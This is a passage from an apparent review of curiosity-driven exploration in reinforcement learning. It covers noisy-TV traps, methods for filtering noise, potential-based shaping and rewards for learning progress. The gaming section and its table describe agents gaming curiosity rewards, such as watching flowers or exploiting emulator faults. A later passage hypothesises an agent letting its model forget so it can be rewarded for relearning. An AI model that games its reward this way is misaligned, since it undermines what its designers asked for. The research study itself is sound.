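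Groth and colleagues' experiments give more direct evidence for the forgetting in step 4. Skills appeared and then vanished as the curiosity reward shifted to something else. They saved a copy of the arm's policy every 100 episodes and later gave five of these copies to a new agent that had to learn to lift a cube. Copies from the middle and later parts of the sampled period helped it about as much as hand-designed practice rewards. Keeping only the final policy would have lost much of what the arm had discovered through curiosity.

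Burda and colleagues describe a different limitation in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. To finish the level, a player must therefore leave two easier doors shut. Opening those doors earns points immediately, and the curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points. The agents found the better plan only rarely, by accident.

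### Testing the game-designer explanation

Burda and colleagues suggest that their agents may have succeeded without a score because game designers are good at using new sights to lead players through a game. Novelty would then lie along the path to the goal, so an agent seeking it would often reach the goal. They do not test this explanation.

Berseth and colleagues' results are a good test, because people designed Tetris too. In Tetris, pieces fall whatever the player does, and a good player keeps the board clear by completing rows. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse over time. Agents with the opposite reward, for keeping to familiar states, learned to play almost perfectly. The novelty-rewarded agents also got worse at two scenarios in the shooting game Doom, where enemies throw fireballs.

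Berseth and colleagues explain this by dividing environments into stable and unstable ones. In a stable environment, little changes unless the agent does something skilful, such as breaking up the regular wall in Breakout, so novelty is a sign of skill. In an unstable one, new things happen whatever the agent does, and skill means keeping them under control, such as by restoring a regular board in Tetris.

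Berseth and colleagues also measured the difference by the entropy of the states that agents visited. In the Atari game Berzerk, novelty seekers' entropy was about 17 units above that of random play, so random play missed much of the game. In Tetris, their entropy was only 1.5 units above that of random play, which is within the margin of error, while that of agents avoiding surprise was about 12 units below random play. By this measure, the Atari games Space Invaders and Assault were unstable, like Tetris. The researchers chose their main test environments for being unstable, so the results show that such games exist but not how common they are.

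A second test adds curiosity rewards to agents that also receive the score. If novelty reliably led to the goal, these rewards should help most in games where points are hard to find. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave several curiosity rewards to the same underlying agent and trained each version for 200 million frames. The rewards clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but on five of six games known for difficult exploration, they did no better than occasional random actions.

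On easier games, a bonus based on pseudo-counts usually lowered the score. Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned all the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which may have made them less effective on other games. Even so, the result suggests that curiosity helps more in Montezuma's Revenge, the field's favourite test game, than in most others.

Avoiding death may also explain part of the agents' success. In Breakout, a player who stays alive keeps scoring, and the agents stayed alive because death returned them to a familiar screen. Designers also chose this restart, but it rewards caution and would work even if the game contained no trail of novelties. Burda and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by restarting agents at random points in the game after each death, but they did not.

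A narrower version of the designer explanation therefore holds. Curiosity produces good play in games where a player must play well to see anything new, and many games work this way because people enjoy it.

### Gaming, side effects and inefficiency

Dharna and colleagues separate systems that exploit a badly chosen reward from systems that exploit a flaw in the environment. They classify some borderline cases by whether researchers fixed the reward or the environment. For curious agents, it is more useful to ask what happened to the exploration the designers wanted. In gaming, the agent collected reward instead of exploring. In a side effect, it explored but also did something nobody had asked for, and in inefficiency, it failed to find reward that was available.

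| Behaviour | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching flowers in Pokémon Red | Gaming | New screens kept paying without any travel |
| Lingering near skulls | Probably gaming | The agent repeated a risky move in a room it already knew |
| Avoiding death | Side effect | The start of the game paid little |
| Breaking the Pong emulator | Side effect, on present evidence | Long rallies led to the fault |
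| Carrying cubes out of the workspace | Side effect | Moving cubes further produced new observations |
| Detachment and lost skills | Inefficiency | The reward or the memory that led back was gone |
| Using up keys too early | Inefficiency | Saving them paid too little |

The block-throwing robots' behavior was somewhere between gaming the curiosity reward and exploring inefficiently. Throwing blocks did teach them something about how objects tumble, but they spent so much time on it that they learned little about stacking.

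Whether a behaviour counts as a failure also depends on what the designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers used a method that rewards new behaviour to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move. The researchers removed the rule that restarted the humanoid when its torso dropped too low. It fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the environment, but it is hard to call it a failure, because the researchers had asked for unusual gaits and had removed the rule themselves.

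Game companies can use the same tendency to test their games, because testers want to find whatever the designers overlooked, including crashes. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses curiosity to make agents explore as much of a 3D game as possible, which can also trigger crashes and drops in frame rate. *CCPT* (2022) combines curiosity with imitation of human players, so that agents explore near the routes people take. Its reward also helps pick out the recordings that contain glitches, such as walls the designers forgot to make solid.

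According to *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), learned agents behave more like human players than scripted agents do, so they are more likely to find the bugs and exploits that players would. Curiosity is one of several ways to direct them. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts trained a population of agents to score goals in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Their method pushes agents towards different ways of scoring, so it searches for variety more than surprise. In a single experiment, the agents found six ways to beat the computer-controlled goalie, similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

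## Methods that try to ignore noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error is rewarded for noise as well as novelty. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways to filter out the noise before the agent receives the reward. Each works in some noisy environments, but most let some noise through in later experiments.

### Features that reveal the agent's action

Pathak and colleagues' inverse dynamics features were an early filter of this kind. Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation:

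1. An encoder network turns the images before and after an action into two lists of features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model predicts the action from both lists. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to make this prediction more accurate.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
4. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

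Step 2 filters out static that plays regardless of what the agent does, so white noise over part of the view did not stop the agent in the Doom maze. The filter failed with the remote control because each new picture revealed the agent's action.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the remote-control test in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They trained agents on curiosity alone and gave them an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Agents using inverse dynamics features did better than agents predicting pixels when the extra action was unavailable, but fell into the noisy-TV trap when it was available.

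The filter can also remove too much. In a driving example from Oh and colleagues, the features should capture both the steering wheel, which the agent controls, and passing vehicles, which it does not. But the positions of other vehicles reveal little about how the agent has just turned the wheel, so step 2 does little to preserve them in the features.

### Random network distillation

The television experiments led Burda and colleagues to a reward that involves no prediction of the future. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks that both start with random weights. The target network, f, never changes. It converts each observation into a list of numbers, which serves as an arbitrary code for that observation. Training adjusts the predictor network, f̂, to reproduce the codes of the observations the agent has met. The reward is the predictor's error:

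r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

*HAC Explore* (2021) describes this as a simple way to measure how often the agent has visited a state. The predictor has trained more on familiar states, so its errors there are smaller.

RND should ignore noise because the code for a given picture is always the same. If a television has ten channels, each showing one still picture, the agent earns reward only until the predictor has learned the ten codes. The channels appear in random order, but the order does not affect the reward.

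Static is harder, because the pictures don't repeat. The random screens in Bhaskara and Wang's grid world had 200 black or white pixels, which allows 2²⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10⁶⁰. A predictor that had learned the target's general rule could give the right code for a new picture, but learning such a rule from scattered examples is slow. When they fed the pixels to RND, it failed in the same way as prediction error. With a version that avoided this failure, the agent's world model had an error of 2.22 on the learnable half of the world, only slightly better than the 2.35 from random movement.

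*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) tested RND with several kinds of noise in a maze where the agent saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it. When four sliding blocks along the route moved at random, RND still explored the whole maze, since a block has only a few possible positions. It did worse when a layer of random pixels covered one frame in four, and even worse when the agent could produce the pixels itself by standing still. Jarrett and colleagues point out that the random layer always left three-quarters of the frames clean, whereas an agent that chooses the noise may hardly see the maze at all.

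*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a weakness in RND too. RND rewards unfamiliar observations but ignores the transitions between them. If pulling a lever takes the agent from one well-known room to another, the agent gets almost no reward for discovering what the lever does, because the codes for both rooms are already familiar.

### Disagreement among several world models

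In 2019 Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed training several world models on the same experience, each from different random starting weights. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = Varᵢ[fᵢ(s, a)]

Suppose three models predict the light switch of the dark room. Early on they might predict 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, which have a variance of about 0.08. After training, all three predict nearly 1 and the variance falls to nearly zero. For the fair coin, all three settle on 0.5. Each is wrong by 0.5 on every flip, but the agent receives no reward because their predictions agree.

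Disagreement between the models fades only once they have seen enough flips to settle on the same average. With complicated noise, each model picks up different accidental patterns, and the disagreement can last a long time. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement resisted the noise in their small grid worlds, where it preserved the benefit of curiosity with and without the television, but not in the video games. It also did considerably worse in Super Mario Bros. when they replaced the photographs with random pixels. They suggest that the estimate of reducible uncertainty fails when the trap contains very many new states.

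The agent can also fail in the opposite way and lose its reward for exploring something that all its models still predict wrongly. This happens when the models converge too early on the same outputs, which Jarrett and colleagues note is common with large models. Training several large models also takes a lot of compute.

### Information gain that counted noise

Disagreement is a practical approximation of information gain. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested two other approximations and found that both struggled in random environments.

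Their simpler agent moved through a grid of ordinary floor, deadly lava, and ice on which its movements had random results. It counted how often each action led to each result, and its reward was the expected change in its estimated probabilities after one more observation. In 10,000 steps it discovered more of the grid than agents with any other reward they tried, but it often slipped into the lava and died while investigating the ice.

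Some of this attention to the ice was genuine learning. An agent can learn from one or two visits that a step forward on ordinary floor moves it one square, but it needs many visits to learn whether it slips 30% or 40% of the time on the ice. A reward that measures knowledge correctly will therefore keep an agent at a source of noise for a while, which was dangerous in this grid.

A second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns its own compressed description of what it sees. Mantiuk and colleagues trained the agent in several small worlds, including one where walls moved at random. In that world, the agent watched the walls instead of exploring. Its observations were highly varied, but it rarely reached the goal.

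The reward's formula helps explain this result. The reward was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Dreamer's description of the new state after seeing the observation and its prediction beforehand. For a fair coin, the prediction is half heads and half tails, and the description afterwards is certain, so the divergence is 1 bit on every flip, however well the agent knows the coin. The reward measured information about how each flip landed, which taught the agent nothing about how coins behave. The experiment is evidence against a common approximation to information gain, but it doesn't show how an exact calculation would perform.

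Mantiuk and colleagues also tried adding a reward for empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. With empowerment as its only reward, the simpler agent stayed in its starting area, where it was safe. With both empowerment and information gain, the agent explored most of the grid but avoided the ice once it had recognized that the ice was uncontrollable, so it found more new states per death.

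### Distance from what the agent remembers

In episodic reachability, a method from Savinov and colleagues, the agent stores observations in memory and is rewarded based on how many steps separate its current observation from the nearest stored one. The true number of steps is unknown, so the researchers trained a network to estimate whether two observations occurred close together or far apart in time.

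Savinov and Lillicrap explain that, with this method, the reward for watching a television should fall once the agent has changed channels for a while, because every show is then in memory, even though the next channel is still unpredictable. The agent also avoided the laser trap in DeepMind Lab. A fresh laser mark on the wall is hard to predict, but it is only one action away from a scene already in memory. Running in circles is also unrewarding, because a second lap shows the agent nothing new.

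The argument assumes a limited number of shows. With an unlimited supply of random pictures, no stored picture resembles the current one, and the network has to learn that pictures with nothing in common can be a single step apart. Hou and colleagues tested a related 2025 method that also measures novelty by distance in time. In a three-room maze without noise, it reached 1,276 of 2,176 possible positions, more than any other method they tried. Its performance fell when standing still produced random photographs. In a separate test on pairs of handwritten digits, it gave larger rewards for random pairs than for predictable ones throughout training.

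*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also learns features from how close together in time states occur, and it did better, though on an easier test. Its agent visited every cell of a 256 by 256 grid that contained a noisy region. The agent had to travel to the noise, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work if the agent could trigger noise from anywhere with a remote control.

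### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to measure the noise directly. The world model in their aleatoric mapping agents, or AMAs, makes two predictions for each pixel: the average value, μ, and the variance around it, σ². The reward is the squared error minus the variance the model expected:

r = ‖s′ − μ‖² − η Σσ²

The sum runs over all the pixels, and η sets how much of the expected noise to subtract. For the fair coin, a trained model predicts a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Each flip has a squared error of 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero. For a light switch the agent has barely tried, the model might predict a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1. When the light comes on, the squared error is 0.64, so the reward is 0.64 − 0.1 = 0.54.

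The model needs an incentive to predict the variance honestly, since a huge value would excuse any error. Training therefore minimizes, for each pixel,

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + λ log σ²

A larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. If a source of noise has a true variance of V, the sum is smallest on average at σ² = V/λ. Substituting this into the reward shows how much of the noise remains:

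V − ηV/λ = V(1 − η/λ)

When η = λ, the noise cancels out of the reward. When λ is much larger than η, most of the noise remains. When λ is smaller than η, the reward for noise is negative, so the agent should avoid it.

The results in Super Mario Bros. broadly follow this calculation. Mavor-Parker and colleagues recorded how far the agent got with different settings, with and without an action that produced random photographs:

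| η | λ | Share of noise left in the reward | Distance without noise | Distance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |

The agent that kept 80% of the noise in its reward progressed farthest in the ordinary game and least in the noisy one. This suggests that strong filtering can also suppress useful curiosity. The model has no advance information about which errors more data would remove, so it may classify some of them as expected noise.

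The right setting also depends on the environment. In the grid worlds, η = λ = 1 should have cancelled the noise, but the agent found 85 new states without noise and only 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to the sparse observations in these worlds, which made the network less likely to predict uncertainty. When they lowered λ to 0.1, the agent found 100 states without noise and 92 with it. They chose such settings by experiment and suggest that future agents might estimate λ from experience.

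AMAs also escaped the trap of the reappearing banks in Bank Heist. One version learned that the police don't chase a driver who robs no banks, and it drove around undisturbed in very long games. It explored well in two of its five runs, extremely well in another two, and stopped exploring in one. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues combined the AMA reward with inverse dynamics features, the car covered more of the maze, but they report that it scored poorly because the trap had been a good source of points.

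The method is least dependable in unexplored territory, where curiosity matters most, because a network's variance estimates can be unreliable on data unlike its training data. The network also needs time to learn the variance of a new source of noise. In Hou and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, AMA rewards for random and predictable pairs both fell to zero after about 400 training steps, but until then they differed enough to draw an agent towards the random pairs.

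### Explaining outcomes in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues start from an example in which a player bets that a hidden die shows six, and loses. Nobody could have foreseen the result, but afterwards the player can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. A player who knows the rules can explain every outcome this way and has nothing to learn from more bets, but one who doesn't know them can't and should keep playing.

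Curiosity in Hindsight turns this into a reward with three networks:

1. After each transition, a generator computes a hindsight code, z, from the state, the action and the outcome. The code should stand for whatever chance contributed, such as the roll of the die.
2. A reconstructor predicts the outcome from the state, the action and z.
3. A critic estimates how strongly z depends on the state and action.

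The reward is

r = (reconstruction error) / λ + (dependence of z on the state and action)

The dependence term stops z from copying the outcome, which would make reconstruction always perfect and leave the agent with no curiosity about anything. Pure chance does not depend on the state or action, so penalizing dependence pushes z to contain only what nobody could have predicted. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero once the networks have learned the environment, provided they can represent it.

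BYOL-Hindsight adds this to BYOL-Explore, a successful agent rewarded for errors in predicting features it learns for itself. In the maze with sliding blocks, BYOL-Explore got little further than the second of four markers when the blocks moved at random. When standing still produced random pixels, it stood still endlessly. BYOL-Hindsight did as well with those pixels as without any noise, but needed slightly longer when the pixels appeared by chance.

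In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the original agent stopped making progress almost immediately when it had only its curiosity reward, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two performed equally well, so the filter did not hurt performance in a predictable game. BYOL-Hindsight also did better in most of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, though the researchers ran each game only once. The maze and Montezuma's Revenge results come from three runs each.

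The results on Bank Heist are weaker evidence. BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher than the original agent, but Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration there by game score, which can be high even when an agent is trapped.

None of these published tests defeats Curiosity in Hindsight, but its design suggests that it would fail on patterns too hard for its critic to detect. If a screen showed the digits of π, a critic too weak to calculate π would find no connection between the digits and anything that came before, so the generator could store each digit in z as if it were random. The reward would vanish, and the agent would ignore a pattern it might have learned with more effort.

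Oh and colleagues built a related method in which a network compresses the features of the next state together with the action, then reconstructs them. The reconstruction error is the reward. They add artificial noise during compression and expect one kind to help with noisy TVs and another to help where rewards are rare. A designer therefore has to know which problem the agent will face.

### A direct comparison

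Hou and colleagues ran five of these approaches in their MountainCar test. The table gives the share of positions and speeds that the agents reached with and without the noisy control:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics features | 91% | 13% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Distance in time from memory | 82% | 54% |
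| Aleatoric mapping | 33% | 13% |

Disagreement held up best of the five, though Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress, covered slightly more with the noise present. Aleatoric mapping did badly even without noise. Its results depend heavily on η and λ, so the settings may partly explain this. The comparison used five runs of a very simple task and did not include Curiosity in Hindsight.

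### The noisy TV as an overestimate of information's value

These filters all try to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. Lidayan and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake is misjudging the value of information. They model the problem as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats what the agent has learned so far as part of its state, so the agent can plan for learning.

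In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives it 21 units of food per step. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush gives 150 units per step, and otherwise the bush gives nothing. Each move between the plants uses up 5 units. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21 / 0.05 = 420, while moving to the bush and staying there even if it is empty is worth only 280. But a caterpillar that can return from an empty bush should expect about 600, so it does best to check the bush.

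Many standard reinforcement learning algorithms choose between plans that can't be changed later. Such an algorithm would compare 420 with 280 and never look at the bush. Adding a curiosity reward for looking can correct this.

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as

V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

where V is the future task reward that an ideal agent would expect, h is everything the agent has observed and h₀ is what it knew at the start. The difference is the extra reward that its observations make possible. Looking at the bush has a high value of information because it can change where the caterpillar eats. Watching static has none, because no picture on the screen could improve any later decision. Prediction error is high in both cases, so a reward based on it greatly overestimates the value of watching. An agent that maximizes the combined reward will then give up real reward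 for static, which makes the noisy TV a case of reward gaming.

The demonstration used a row of eight states with a task reward at the far end. Near the start, an action called "watch TV" moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states, so the world model could predict the result only half the time. When the weight on curiosity was 4 or more, which made watching worth about 1 per step on average, the agent reliably settled on the television and collected almost no task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that a bonus that never fades may pull the final policy away from the best one.

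### What potential-based shaping guarantees, and its cost

Lidayan and colleagues' remedy changes how the agent receives the bonus. The designer chooses a potential, φ, which is a number for how desirable the agent's situation and knowledge are. The agent is then paid for changes in the potential:

F = γφ(new) − φ(old)

Suppose a television has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.99. The agent receives a reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9 for reaching the television and 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 for each further step in front of it. If it stays forever, the discounted total of those small losses is −9.9, which exactly cancels the first reward. Leaving the television produces the same discounted loss, so the agent gains nothing overall by watching.

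The cancellation is general. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the starting one survives:

return with the bonus = real return − φ(h₀)

A potential-based bonus lowers every policy's return by the same constant, so the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for potentials that depend on the current state. Lidayan and colleagues extended the result to potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed, and also proved that any bonus without this form will mislead the agent in some environment.

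The extended theorem applies when training searches for the best learning algorithm. Ordinary training searches for the best policy within one episode, where the potential at the final step doesn't cancel, so a policy could gain by ending the episode in front of the television. To prevent this, Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit. Its increases must eventually become negligible, and so must the incentive. In a world of 100 levers, for example, the potential φ can be the number of levers the agent has tried. With this bonus, their agent tried more levers and still settled on the one that gave a reward. Another agent, given a bonus for varied choices, kept switching between levers after it had found the right one.

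Prediction error does not meet the condition, since it rises in front of a television and falls when the agent looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials: the error of a fixed model on the current state, and the best accuracy the world model had reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. In the row of eight states, their agent found the task reward sooner than an agent without a bonus and did not get stuck. However, the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them larger in the half of the row that contained the goal, so the bonus also guided the agent toward the goal.

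Even with the guarantee, a designer has to find a useful potential, because a poor one is harmless but may not help. When Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley as a potential in MountainCar, learning was no faster, but the greatest distance reached so far worked much better. A potential with an upper limit also runs out, so the designer must refresh the fixed model and transitions from time to time. The designer can do this only between episodes, and must keep the set of transitions the same long enough for the potential to settle.

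The biggest drawback of potential-based shaping is that it gives agents with only a curiosity reward no reason to prefer exploring to watching television. Shaping protects the task reward by adding the same amount, −φ(h₀), to every policy's return. If there is no task reward, that amount is the whole return, so all policies are equally good.

### What each filter assumes

Each method contains an assumption about which unpredictable things deserve attention:

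| Method | What earns reward | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics features | Surprises tied to the agent's actions | Noise that the agent switches on |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar observations | A supply of pictures that never repeat |
| Disagreement | Outcomes on which models differ | Noise too varied for the models to settle |
| Episodic reachability | Observations many steps from memory | Random pictures unlike anything stored |
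| Aleatoric mapping | Errors larger than the expected noise | Wrong estimates of the noise |
| Curiosity in Hindsight | Outcomes that hindsight can't explain | Probably, rules too hard for its networks to find |

Better networks would help with the last two rows, and more data would help with disagreement. But the assumption behind inverse dynamics features fails because an agent can control when static appears without being able to learn anything from it.

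Even a perfect noise filter would not stop a curious agent from seeking useless information. Lidayan and colleagues imagine an "infinite TV" with endless different channels, all showing useless information. If each channel has its own regular pattern, nothing on it is noise, and an agent that watches them all keeps learning. The information is useless only relative to a task, which a purely curious agent does not have.

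## Rewarding learning progress, and how progress can be manufactured

Noise filters start from the prediction error and try to remove the part that comes from chance. Schmidhuber's 1991 method skips that step by rewarding the agent only for how much the error falls after training. The agent therefore gets no reward for watching static, where the error never falls, or for predicting a fact it has mastered, where the error can't fall any further.

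Rewarding learning progress reverses the choice between the corridor and the screen. Successive visits to the corridor had errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so they now earn 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. At a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.495) = 0.99 and the screen is worth nothing, so giving future rewards more weight no longer leads the agent to choose the screen.

### Measuring the fall in error

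Rewarding learning progress requires the software to measure that progress correctly. The method that takes the least compute is to test the world model on the transition it has just trained on, but this mismeasures progress when there is noise.

Suppose each training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. The model gives the fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, and the coin lands heads. Training raises the prediction to 0.55, so the error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the agent earns 0.05. Then the coin lands tails. The prediction drops to 0.495, the error on that flip falls from 0.55 to 0.495, and the agent earns 0.055. The model has learned nothing about the coin, but the agent earns a tenth of the prediction error on every flip, so in this simple case rewarding improvement is equivalent to rewarding error at a tenth of the scale.

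Bhaskara and Wang tested this one-step measure in their half-noisy grid world. An agent rewarded with it learned far more about the learnable half than an agent rewarded for prediction error, but less than one that moved at random. They found that a single training step could sharply reduce the error on any cell, noisy or not, so the agent's exploration was scattered.

The test is not direct evidence against the original 1991 design, which used a separate module to estimate the world model's reliability. Such an estimate can average over many coin flips.

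In his 2010 overview, Schmidhuber requires both the old and new models to be tested on everything the agent has observed. This removes the false reward. If the agent's history contains 50 heads and 50 tails, moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55 reduces the error on the heads and increases it on the tails by the same amount. But each test takes more computation as the history grows, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that the practical systems built up to then had tested only parts of the history. Two recent methods replace the full test with a second network.

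### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues call their method Learning Progress Monitoring. Its second network, the error model, estimates how badly the world model previously predicted a given transition.

1. The world model predicts the next image, and the software records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. The record goes into a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments.
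3. At regular intervals, the world model trains on the agent's stored experience and the error model trains on the queue. The errors in the queue date from before this update.
4. At each later step, the agent's reward is the old error that the error model expects, minus the error that the updated world model actually makes.

As a formula, with g for the error model,

r = g(s, a) − log MSE

The error model matters most when the noise is varied. Some random photographs are close to the world model's prediction and others are far from it, so a single photograph can produce a positive or a negative reward. Once the error model has learned the average error, these rewards cancel out.

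Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant, and that it is zero when there is no information gain. The proof assumes, among other things, that the noise follows a bell curve. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. A large gain does guarantee a large reward, but the reward can also be large when the gain is small.

Using logarithms also removes the limit on the total reward from one fact, which with plain errors can't exceed the initial error. Halving the error from 0.64 to 0.32 earns log 2, or about 0.69, and so does halving it from 0.0064 to 0.0032. In the corridor, where each visit halves the error, every visit would earn 0.69 for as long as the halving continued. Real networks eventually stop improving, which limits the problem. In the test with pairs of handwritten digits, the rewards for random and predictable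 pairs stayed about equal and reached zero after roughly 150 training steps.

In the three-room maze, the agent reached 1,434 of 2,176 positions when the middle room had a noisy wall, and 1,340 when standing still produced random photographs. No other method reached as many in either case. Its average over the noisy versions and the ordinary maze was 1,348, which implies about 1,269 in the ordinary maze, slightly fewer than the 1,276 reached by the method based on distance in time. A flickering wall should not make an agent explore better, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

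In MountainCar, the learning-progress method's advantage was its stability when the noisy control was added. Its coverage of positions and speeds fell from 76.5% to 67.0%, while coverage by the method that rewards disagreement between world models fell from 91% to 61%. But the six-point lead with noise is weak evidence, because the learning-progress results had a standard deviation of nearly 15 percentage points over five runs. Without noise, four of the six other methods covered more than learning progress did.

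Hou and colleagues also trained agents on Atari games, where they combined the curiosity reward with the score and made the idle buttons replace the screen with a random photograph. The learning-progress agent scored 3.9% less with this noise than without it in Space Invaders, 4.7% less in Up'n Down and 0.3% more in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that had done best in Space Invaders without the noise fell to a score of zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress agent began earning points within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million. The learning-progress agent's curiosity reward faded as the known rooms became familiar, then jumped when it entered a new area.

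### Curiosity-Critic

Hou and colleagues compare the present error with a past one, while Bhaskara and Wang compare it with the error that will remain once the world model has learned all it can.

They arrive at this by starting from the full-history test. Suppose the world model's error on one picture is 7 when the agent sees it, and later training reduces it to 4, then 2, then 1. The separate improvements are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. The same total comes from subtracting the last error from the first, 7 − 1, without testing the model in between. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, the improvement over its whole history therefore adds up to a simple sum, with one term for each visit:

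r = (error now) − (error at the end of training)

The agent can't know its final error in advance, so a network called the critic estimates it. At each step:

1. The world model predicts the observation, and the software measures the error.
2. The world model trains on the observation.
3. The software measures the error again, and the critic trains to predict this new error.
4. The reward is the error from step 1 minus the critic's updated estimate.

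With e for the world model's error and φ for the critic's estimate, the reward is

r = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

In the grid world's noisy half, the best possible predictions have an average error of about 7.07. If the world model's error on a noisy cell is 7.1 and the critic's estimate is 7.07, the agent's reward is the difference, 0.03. For a learnable cell with an error of 5 and an estimate of 2, the reward would be 3.

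The critic has an easier task than the world model because it only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict. In the experiment, its estimates for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400 of 35,000. Mistakes also tend to correct themselves. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data.

Bhaskara and Wang compared the method with several others, averaging over five runs. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half of the grid and the share of time the agent spent there late in training.

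| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 | 32% |
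| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation on the pictures | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

Curiosity-Critic's world model also learned the fastest. Its error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation on position and 34,400 for the one-step measure.

Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor score for visit counts to time wasted on noisy cells, but the random walker spent more time there and learned much more. The order of the visits may matter, though they did not test this. The world model takes one training step per observation, and a step on noise may damage what it has learned elsewhere.

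The grid also makes the critic's task easier. Each cell is described by its row and column, and the noise begins at a column boundary, so the critic can generalize from a few visits to a noisy column to all 30 cells in it. Noise scattered around the grid would be harder to recognize. The version with a separate estimate for each cell could not generalize in this way. It still ended with a low error, but took 25,300 steps to get below 3. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in video games or simulated robotics, and they did not compare it with disagreement between several world models.

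Because the critic's estimate includes errors that this particular world model will never remove, the agent also stops seeking out patterns that its network can't learn, such as the digits of π. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of a limited network.

### Forgetting and learning again

If an agent earns reward whenever its world model improves, it might earn more by letting the model get worse first. Neural networks often forget old material when they train on new material, so the agent could stay away from a place until the model had forgotten it, then return and earn reward for learning it again.

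Suppose training reduces the model's error on a picture from 1 to 0, but the model forgets the picture while the agent is elsewhere, and the error rises back to 1. The one-step measure gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it returns to the picture. Curiosity-Critic does the same if its critic has correctly estimated a final error of 0. Neither method subtracts reward when the error rises again.

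The full-history test does penalize forgetting, but the penalty may be too small. If the history contains the picture ten times, forgetting raises the total error by 10. The agent's return adds an eleventh copy, so relearning lowers the total by 11, and the agent gains a net reward of 1. Discounting makes the scheme less rewarding because the loss comes before the gain. At a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 11 that comes 20 steps after the loss is worth only about 9, which is less than the 10 lost.

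Bhaskara and Wang point out that the one-step rewards give an agent no incentive to protect what its model has already learned. Neither they nor Hou and colleagues tested whether agents exploit this, so the loop remains a hypothesis. Groth and colleagues' robots lost skills as their curiosity shifted, which is evidence that forgetting happens, but the robots were rewarded for prediction error and were not forgetting in order to earn more reward.

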